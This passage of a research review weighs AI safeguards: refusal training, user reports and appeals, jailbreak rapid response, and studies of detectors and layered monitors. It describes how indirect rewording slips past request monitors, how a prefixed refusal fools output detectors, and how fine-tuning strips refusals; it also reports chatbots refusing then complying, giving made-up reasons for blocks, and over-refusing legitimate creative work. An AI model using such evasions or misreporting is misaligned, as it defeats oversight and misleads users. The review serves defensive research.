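The Center's newest report, *Safety Not Found* (November 2026), found that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful. The share rose to 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. Harmful responses included ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where the child seemed to be in crisis. These figures come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT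 Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which gives no sample size, scoring rules or reply from OpenAI. The 41% is therefore hard to compare with the 53% from *Fake Friend*.

### Common Sense Media's review of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, gives much more detail. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August and half after. Most accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17. The teen mode uses the same model as before, with added settings, instructions, detectors and interface features.

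In these tests, ChatGPT mostly refused harmful requests. It refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the main test and generally didn't supply self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. It was less consistent about violence. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it said it wouldn't, then began the scene in the next sentence.

This is a much better result than the Center's, although both groups tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in the same year. The two groups may have used prompts of different difficulty or defined "harmful" differently. The Center also tested for emotional dependence, which the institute found to be a widespread problem.

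The institute mainly criticized what ChatGPT said alongside its refusals. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a medical professional. ChatGPT gave one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on depression prompts it fell from 63% to 3%. The share that urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. In one exchange, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager get pills for exam week but suggested no adult, hotline or doctor, which would count as a success under a scoring rule that looked only for harmful instructions.

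A refusal doesn't alert anyone else either, so OpenAI has added notifications for parents. The institute tested these on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. The broader tests, which lasted weeks, produced four alerts.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. OpenAI says much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute checked its accounts and found some above and some below the roughly three hours OpenAI had specified. OpenAI also says its own larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed hotline resources to more under-18 users during the period.

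Testers using ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to teen mode in seven days. OpenAI says its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. Relying on the model to weigh context is therefore limited, because the model can adapt its answers to a child but can't protect the child in other ways unless the rest of the product acts on the same information.

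The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* has weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline in referrals. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. It discloses that it receives money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

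Other reviews by Common Sense Media also suggest that models learn refusals best for openly dangerous requests, provided the developer makes the effort. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Common Sense Media (2026) found weak guardrails and frequent sexual and violent material in Grok, xAI's chatbot.

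### Open-weight models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the main safeguard left once its weights are public. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, without the developer's detectors. The developer can't do much with a user report either, because it has no account to suspend and no way to recall the copy.

Users can also undo the training. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can quickly weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company could inspect the examples, but nobody can inspect what people do with a downloaded model. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the refusals,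 though less, so a business that adapts a model to its own needs may accidentally make the model less safe.

The consequences are clearest for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, warned in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, with no chance of detection. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count covers only what its analysts found and doesn't show how many videos came from open-weight models. But once an offender has a suitable model on his own computer, the material usually can't be detected until he shares it.

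Developers can make open-weight models harder to misuse by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the data used to train several language models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such documents and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Filtering may also work less well for images, since a model that has learned about children and adult nudity from separate pictures may be able to combine them.

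### Unreliable and blunt

Critics object that refusals fail too often to be the main safeguard and turn away people with good reasons to ask. In Anthropic's own tests, refusal training alone let through 86% of one set of automated attacks, which supports the first objection.

The best reply to doubts about reliability is that developers can still improve refusals a great deal. *Killer Apps* found that results varied widely between companies. Retraining can also help quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, less than two months after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress, and it reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI set those standards itself, so the figure is better evidence that training can change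 the model's behavior than that the new behavior is safe.

The complaint that refusals are blunt applies mainly to the older, all-or-nothing kind. Safe completions give a legitimate user part of an answer where o3 might have given none, and OpenAI's reviewers clearly preferred them.

This reply is convincing for people who ask once and accept the answer, including many who ask on impulse, but much weaker for people who keep trying. If simple workarounds can double the share of harmful responses, as the Center found, a determined attacker will probably get past the model, and a developer that relies on refusals alone has no other way to stop him.

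## The case for acting on reports

A developer that acts on reports leaves a conversation alone until someone complains about it. Most conversations never lead to a complaint, so most people can ask and write what they like without a detector interrupting them or a reviewer reading along. People who complain have usually seen the output and may have information about it that a detector lacks.

The groups closest to this position campaign for free expression and civil liberties, and they mostly write about governments. Some of their arguments apply better than others to a company's own detectors.

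### Free expression

Jacob Mchangama heads The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. In *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, he contrasts two approaches to AI. Under "User Empowerment", AI is a neutral tool and the people who misuse it are responsible for the harm, so the law should punish fraud or harassment committed with AI. "Preemptive Safetyism" treats some speech as harmful in itself and "seeks to block it before it's even created". Mchangama thinks the second approach risks turning AI into a tool of censorship.

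One of his examples is Google's Gemini. India's government complained that one of the chatbot's answers about Prime Minister Narendra Modi was illegal, and Google then limited what Gemini would say about him for much of 2024. The example shows how information can be lost, but it is weak support for acting on reports, because Google was responding to a complaint. Governments can also complain, and a company may find their complaints harder to dismiss than a user's.

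Over-blocking of political subjects has also declined. In 2024, The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots on 268 prompts about controversial but legal subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40%. When it repeated the tests in 2025, they refused about 25%. By October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) described outright refusals as rare, but still found companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation vague.

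Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies and lawmakers to meet standards of necessity, proportionality and transparency. Those standards allow some proactive detection. Checking uploads against a list of confirmed CSAM would probably meet them, because the images are already illegal and matching them requires little judgement about meaning. A detector for "disinformation" would be harder to justify, because someone has to decide what is true.

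The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two American digital rights groups, make a related argument about the right to receive information. They filed a court brief (EFF and CDT, 2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. EFF warns that without constitutional protection for chatbot outputs, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The groups also argue that outputs reflect the developer's expressive choices, and filtering could be one such choice. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a law that requires filters than against a company that installs them.

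### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. EFF (2025) gives the examples of people asking how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship, and warns that people would hold back if they lacked privacy. Its article is about police demands for chat logs and doesn't discuss developers' own detectors or CSAM. EFF asks companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive.

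EFF also points out that when a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police will eventually ask for it. A detector that saves flagged conversations for review creates a collection of the most sensitive ones, while one that blocks an answer and saves nothing adds little to what the police could demand. Reporting an answer also exposes a conversation to the company's staff, but the user has chosen to do so.

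Legal duties to report could increase the pressure on companies to monitor chats. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, politicians pressed OpenAI to change its safety practices. Geist (2026) objected that making companies legally responsible for reporting private chats to the police would encourage more corporate surveillance.

### What a complainant can add

Some outputs are harmful only because of facts that a detector doesn't have. A chatbot might falsely say that a named teacher has a criminal conviction. The sentence would be ordinary if it were true, and the teacher is best placed to know that it is false. Similarly, an image of a woman in a swimsuit could be an advertisement or a fake picture of a colleague who never agreed to it. A report supplies the missing fact, whereas a stricter detector would just block more of these statements and images, including harmless ones.

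Reports can also reveal harms that nobody planned for, because users can complain about things that a detector's training examples don't contain. But a company that checks complaints only against its existing rules will miss unexpected harms. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four AI companion services how many reports they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms between July and September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* explains that one of them, Chub AI, didn't specifically mention self-harm in its terms and took no action on it.

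### From the feedback button to the appeal

ChatGPT users can report an answer by tapping the thumbs-down button below it, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's instructions. People can report a shared conversation from the shared page. OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, which asks for a link if there is one, any helpful details and whether the person thinks the material is illegal. These options work well for material on OpenAI's own pages, but a person who finds a harmful image elsewhere may not know which company's model made it.

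The next step is triage, or sorting the reports and deciding which need attention. OpenAI uses automated systems and trained staff for this. It also accepts reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that work with the company by agreement or because the law requires it, and reviews their reports under the same policies as everyone else's. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* says the company aims to review reports and appeals within 10 business days, though complex ones may take longer.

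If the reviewers find a violation, they can warn the user, restrict or close the account, or stop people from sharing the material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. None of these measures stops the model from giving the same answer to someone else. To prevent this, the developer has to change the model or its filters. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other material, then add filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources.

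People who report harmful AI outputs may get no reply. When researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland reported 20 harmful answers, OpenAI replied to one within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the other reports, but people who get no reply have little reason to send another.

The last step is an appeal by the person whose account or material the company restricted. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service. At Anthropic, a banned user logs in to their account and fills out a form, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

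About 3% of these appeals succeeded in each half of 2025. In the first half, Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The low success rate may mean that most of the bans were correct or that reviewers were reluctant to change earlier decisions, and the totals don't show which.

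A small company can add a report button cheaply, but it also needs staff to read the reports. Among the four companion services in eSafety's review, Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, while Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it. Character.AI and Chai said they removed reported images of child sexual exploitation, self-harm or pornography and banned the accounts involved.

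### Google Play's reporting rule

Google requires a reporting tool in Android apps that generate content with AI. It announced the rule in October 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, 2023), and the rule took effect early the next year. Under Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy, users must be able to report offensive material without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. On the Android Developers Blog (2024), Google told developers that monitoring user feedback was especially important in apps with generative AI.

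Google's policy requires developers to prevent their apps from generating restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, rather than rely on reports alone. Google therefore treats reports as a way to find what the preventive measures missed.

This arrangement has a gap when one company builds the model and another builds the app. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, uses the example of My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. Users reported bad answers to Snapchat, but OpenAI didn't require Snapchat to pass the reports on. The same fault might affect many other apps, but the company best able to correct it might never hear about it. The paper also notes that the web version of an app may lack the report button that Google requires on Android.

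It proposes letting users report to both companies. It strongly supports user reporting, calling it "an essential last line of defense", but not as a replacement for detection, since it also recommends that developers turn on content filters by default.

### A study of 14 AI tools and their users

The best evidence on how companies treat reports and appeals comes from *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers the published policies of 14 web-based tools for generating text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, all from companies headquartered in the United States. The researchers collected 51 web pages in late 2024 and sorted the relevant passages by what the companies prohibited, how they looked for violations and how they responded. At least two people coded every document.

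The companies explained what they prohibited much better than what users could do if a tool produced it. Only five of the 14 tools' policies described a general way to report problematic output. Six described a channel for copyright complaints, for which American law already sets out a procedure. But 12 made users ultimately responsible for what they entered, what the tool produced and how they used it.

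Appeals were just as scarce. Five tools clearly offered an appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals were for account restrictions. Users often could not appeal when a tool blocked a picture. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

In the second part of the study, Gao and colleagues looked at how Reddit users described moderation. They searched seven forums about six of the tools, found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. They focused on creative work, such as stories and pictures.

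Users of all six tools gave examples of the systems blocking malicious requests, including requests for pornography, scams and hate speech, and some were pleased. But users of all six also complained that the systems ignored context, such as by treating fictional violence as real. One person couldn't use the word "headshot" to ask for a portrait. Another described "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything". Free-expression groups see this self-censorship as a harm of proactive blocking that wouldn't show up in a count of blocked requests.

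Users of three tools also complained about appeals, describing long waits, missing replies or answers that explained nothing. One user said it took five months to get an OpenAI account back. Users of five tools complained that they couldn't tell which rule they had broken. When they asked the chatbot, the reason it gave was sometimes made up.

Reddit users who discuss moderation are probably more annoyed by it than most, so the study's sample can't show how common these problems are. The researchers couldn't check whether each complaint was justified. Their policy count may be too low, because they searched the companies' websites by hand, and a tool can have a report button that its policies don't mention. Companies have also changed their policies since 2024.

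The findings support the complaint that detectors and refusals get in the way of legitimate work, but they also suggest that many companies hadn't built a reporting system good enough to replace them. Gao and colleagues recommend clear instructions for reporting and appeals, and warnings or modified outputs instead of outright blocks when the system is likely to be wrong. Gao told the University of Chicago that the present systems had hampered users' creativity.

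### Rapid response

A report about one output can help a developer stop many similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this for jailbreaks. They argued that since no defence had proved invulnerable, developers should also get better at repairing defences after a failure.

The developer starts with one or a few jailbreaks that worked. It has a language model write many variations that use the same strategy for different harmful requests, then trains a detector on the variations together with harmless requests. "Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" calls writing these variations "jailbreak proliferation". It gives the developer enough training examples without waiting for hundreds of real attacks.

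Peng and colleagues tested five versions of this approach on three language models and six attack strategies. They gave each defence a few examples of successful attacks, then measured how often new attacks got through. Some new attacks used the same strategy as the examples, and others used a variant that was not in the examples.

Retraining the detector worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of the unfamiliar variants by more than 15. Without generated examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated 1,000 attempts per strategy. The retrained detector blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

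These results show that a developer can learn a lot from a single report, but not that the report will come early enough. The researchers assumed that someone or something would recognise the harmful answers after users had received them, and simulated only what happened next.

The method's value therefore depends on how much harm occurs before the repair. As a rough calculation,

harm before the repair = r × t × h,

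where r is the number of harmful outputs per day, t is the number of days until the developer has noticed and fixed the problem, and h is the harm from each output. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 200 spam emails a day and the repair takes five days. The developer has let through 1,000 spam emails, which is a nuisance. If the output is a working recipe for a mass-casualty weapon, h is so large that a single success may be unacceptable, however quickly the repair follows.

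Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate when one output can directly cause substantial harm. Rapid response should work better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer may notice and close the gap before the attacker has finished.

Later work has tried to shorten the delay. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that treats requests unlike its training data as possible new attacks. It flagged 96% of unfamiliar attacks and blocked all the attacks in the test after a median of two updates, half as many as LlamaGuard, an existing detector, needed. It also kept more of its accuracy on familiar material, with an F1 score of 85% against LlamaGuard's 80%. Because this kind of system doesn't depend on user complaints, it is closer to proactive detection than to a reporting system.

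Developers now use rapid response in real products, including in Anthropic's safeguards for its more capable models. However, *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can corrupt the retraining. Reaction and detection can also work together, as in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic responded to a newly discovered jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with a better detector.

### Bug bounties and outside flaw reports

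Developers can encourage useful reports through bug bounties, which pay people who find a weakness and tell the company before others exploit it. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages describe a bounty programme for model safety and a separate channel for public vulnerability reports. Anthropic also has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. The company asks people who report other safety problems to include enough detail for staff to reproduce them.

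Peng and colleagues suggest that bounties may help developers learn of jailbreaks in time. Anthropic's experience offers some support, since a bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in its first generation of detectors. But someone who can make more money from a weakness than the bounty pays may keep it secret.

A bounty also covers only the problems the company has chosen to pay for. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders might have no suitable programme to report it to, and might worry that the testing broke the company's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing more from software security, where outsiders have long had established ways to report flaws. It calls for a standard report format, so that companies can reproduce flaws and sort reports more easily, and for disclosure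 programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

They also call for shared infrastructure to send reports to every company a flaw might affect, because jailbreaks and other flaws often carry over between developers' models. This would help with the My AI problem, where a complaint reaches only the company that runs the app. It would do less for the teacher falsely accused of a crime, who has no general flaw to demonstrate and mainly needs the chatbot to stop repeating the accusation.

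## Do detectors catch what the model fails to refuse?

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 90 and answers 10. A detector that flags 90 of the 100 requests has a recall of 90%, but if those are the 90 the model refused, it stops none of the harmful answers. A detector that flagged only the 10 requests the model answered would stop all of them, with a recall of just 10%.

What a detector adds therefore depends on the requests that the model would answer. The share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer is

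a × (1 − r),

where a is the share that the model answers and r is the detector's recall on those. Its recall on refused requests doesn't come into it. Flagging a refused request can still be useful, because the flag may lead a reviewer to the account, but it doesn't block anything harmful.

The case for detection assumes that r is high, meaning detectors and refusals fail on different requests. Most published tests can't show whether this is true, because they report a single recall figure for all harmful items.

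### One request in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured monitors' recall separately on requests the model answered and requests it refused. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public test collections, with three versions of each request. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it. A language model wrote the missing versions. Two other models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample, though they had some trouble telling direct from blunt.

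Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect.

Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer, indirect form. To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder and the model was right to answer them, Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

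Karne then ran seven detectors on the same requests. Four are separate language models that read the text. The other three, two activation probes and Latent Guard, read Gemma's internal states. Latent Guard compares those states with the ones that known harmful and harmless requests produce. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real conversations. The first two columns of results below are for the indirect wording.

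| Detector | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

All seven detectors flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 (gpt-oss-safeguard) to 6.4 (Llama Guard 3). Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests but only 15% of indirect ones, so a developer who tested it only on blunt requests would have overestimated how well it works.

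A looser threshold helped only partly. When Karne let the four text detectors flag 10% of harmless requests, they still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average, and missed more than a third of the 344.

When Karne split the results into eight categories of harm, the four text detectors together did worse on answered requests in every category, by factors of 1.13 to 1.88. This suggests that the gap does not arise only because the answered requests concerned less serious subjects. The result was weaker with a second model, Qwen3-32B. On indirect requests, the factor ranged from 3.4 down to 1.0, where 1.0 means no gap.

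### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that models and detectors both treat bluntness as evidence of harm. When requests were worded more softly but had the same aim, Gemma's internal states looked less like those for harmful requests. Qwen3Guard's internal states shifted in the same way.

Karne also tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal states directly. Karne averaged the difference between the detector's states for indirect and blunt versions of some requests, then added that difference while the detector read other, indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. Adding a difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. So bluntness can set off this detector even when it has nothing to do with harm. Karne tested only one detector this way and says the result is consistent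 with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Combining the detectors didn't help much, as expected if they all have this weakness. The best pair, which flagged a request if either detector did, reduced the misses from 153 to 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests instead of 1%. At the same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held the combinations to a 1% false positive rate, no such pair beat the best single detector, and all seven detectors together missed 184.

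Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the rest for testing. The table shows its recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered and how often it wrongly flagged two kinds of harmless request. The last column covers questions such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training | Recall on answered requests | Harmless, indirect wording | Harmless, alarming word |
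|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with extra harmless examples and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The version with 98% recall was trained on indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it treated indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data mostly fixed this, and recall was still 89%. On 24 collections of harmful requests it hadn't been trained on, this new version had an average recall of 55%, compared with 44% for the original detector. But it wrongly flagged more than 9% of harmless questions containing an alarming word, up from 0.4% before training.

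Adding standard examples of harmless requests that look harmful to a detector's training data can make it miss more harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these examples to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on harmful requests that the model answered fell to about 4%. Many of the examples were indirect questions on sensitive subjects, and the detector apparently learned to let such questions through.

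These results are a serious problem for developers who check only requests, as all seven detectors did. They are much less relevant to checking outputs, because a usable recipe has to contain the steps even if the request hides its purpose. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also check answers, and they stopped most of the attacks that got past refusals on human-written weapons prompts. Karne's finding is more relevant to Google's probes for Gemini, which check only requests, though Google trained them specifically to recognise cyberattacks.

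### Probes that repeat the model's decision

An activation probe relies on the model's internal states, which may contain little evidence of harm if the model hasn't recognised a request as harmful.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open-weight models. They built 38 detectors that read a model's internal states, either at the end of the user's request or just before the model starts to answer. The main test used 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful ones with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words.

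The researchers treated each model's refusals as if they came from a detector. To keep the comparison fair, they set every real detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically about one in twenty.

Across the 15 models, the median refusal rate for harmful requests was 32%. Latent Guard caught a median of 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read the states just before the answer. Within a single model, the second method typically improved on refusals by about 7 percentage points, less than the 12-point difference between the medians.

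The improvement depends on two kinds of disagreement between the detector and the model:

gain = (1 − q) × h₁ − q × (1 − h₂).

Here q is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, h₁ is the share of answered ones that the detector flags, and h₂ is the share of refused ones that it flags. With the median values, the detector gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 percentage points, from answered requests. It loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, by missing requests that the model refused.

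But many of those "answered" requests probably needed no detector. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in different words.

Mishra and colleagues also looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A detector that judges the request should give it a similar score whichever model it reads. Scores from the detectors that clearly beat refusals instead followed each model's decision, so they were mostly early predictions of whether the model would refuse. The detectors whose scores followed the decision less closely did no better than refusals in the main test.

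Llama Guard 3, a separate detector, did better than most here, catching about 40% without access to the model's internal states. It had the lowest recall in Karne's test. The two tests used different rewordings, and Karne allowed far fewer false alarms, so a detector's ranking in one test is a poor guide to its ranking in another.

These results are a reason not to rely on a simple probe as an independent check, but they don't rule out using more complex probes or ones that read the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's production probe, for example, monitors the whole exchange, which should make it less dependent on whether the model detected the danger at the start.

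### Checking finished pictures

Developers of image generators can test output detection more directly, by producing harmful pictures in private and seeing which ones their detectors catch. In April 2026, OpenAI published results from such tests in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

The product has detectors at two points. The prompt layer checks the request before the system makes an image. The image layer checks any images the user supplies, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that broke its rules, then had an automated grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus to identify violations. OpenAI scored both layers on the same violating images, so the results show how often both layers caught the same image.

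| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of violating images caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the image layer caught 598 of the 685 violating images, or 87.3%. The prompt layer caught 529, including 60 that the image layer missed. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. OpenAI's detectors stopped most of the harmful images the model actually produced, which is the kind of recall Karne's study calls for.

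Thinking mode lets the model reason about a request and use tools before it makes an image. OpenAI trained it with safe completions, so it often turns a harmful request into an acceptable image. Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as standard mode, but the detectors caught a smaller share of them, so the final results for the two modes were almost identical.

If the detectors had kept their recall of 96.1%, they would have missed about 18 of thinking mode's violating images instead of 58. The drop in recall cancelled nearly all the benefit of the safer model. The prompt layer's recall fell most, from 77% in standard mode to 48% in thinking mode.

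One would expect this if the model had learned to handle the obvious requests itself, leaving the less obvious ones to the detectors. That explanation would also fit Karne's results, though OpenAI's detectors did far better than most of Karne's. OpenAI didn't test this explanation. Thinking mode can also search the web, and the resulting pictures may be harder to judge for other reasons.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar test from September. The system showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts with one new model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The prompts were again written to provoke unsafe images, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

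With Sunburst, the better of the two new models, the system blocked about 99% of the sexual prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, and about 78% of such prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. Sexual content is usually visible in the picture, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document. This suggests that checking the output works best when the harm is visible in it.

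When OpenAI added refusals to the detectors on an older product, its image generator, the system produced less unsafe output but also rejected more allowed requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an automated test built from thousands of conversations with outside testers. With only the detectors, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and correctly accepted 94.1% of allowed requests. With the chat model's refusals added, it avoided unsafe output in 97.1% of cases but accepted only 85.6% of allowed requests.

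Refusals cut the remaining unsafe outputs by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongly rejected requests more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%. That trade-off may be worth it to prevent sexual images of children, but probably not to prevent cartoon violence. It may have changed since March 2025, because thinking mode can now offer a safe picture where an earlier model would have refused.

### Answers that only look like refusals

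A model can decline a request and then carry it out anyway, as ChatGPT did with the gun scene in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. A detector that checks answers should catch such cases, but the opening refusal easily misleads some detectors.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers and tested nine detectors on them. The detectors sometimes changed their verdict from harmful to harmless, even though the harmful content was unchanged. Adding unrelated sentences had much less effect on the most vulnerable detectors, so their verdicts didn't change simply because text had been added.

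The researchers traced this partly to training data. One widely used collection contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. The labels may be correct, but a detector trained on them can learn that any answer containing a refusal is safe. Two detectors trained on a collection with more varied safe answers were much less vulnerable.

Feng and colleagues then found and suppressed a few components inside the detectors that contributed to the error. Across seven detectors, the average share of harmful answers that could be passed off as harmless in this way fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The detectors still recognised genuine refusals and ordinary harmful answers about as well as before.

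A detector that reads the output may therefore still share the model's mistakes if its training examples came from models that either fully refused or fully complied. This fault seems easier to fix than the one Karne found, because the harmful content is in the text.

### Two detectors that each catch 90%

Developers often run several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards miss the same items.

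Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of harmful outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, so only 10 in every 1,000 harmful outputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same outputs, 100 in every 1,000 get past both, and the second detector adds only cost and false alarms.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that check the same input:

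P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detectors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, both detectors would miss 55 of every 1,000 harmful outputs, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

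*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar real example. It tested safeguards for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting files, on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models used as detectors each missed 10.5% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did (29 actions).

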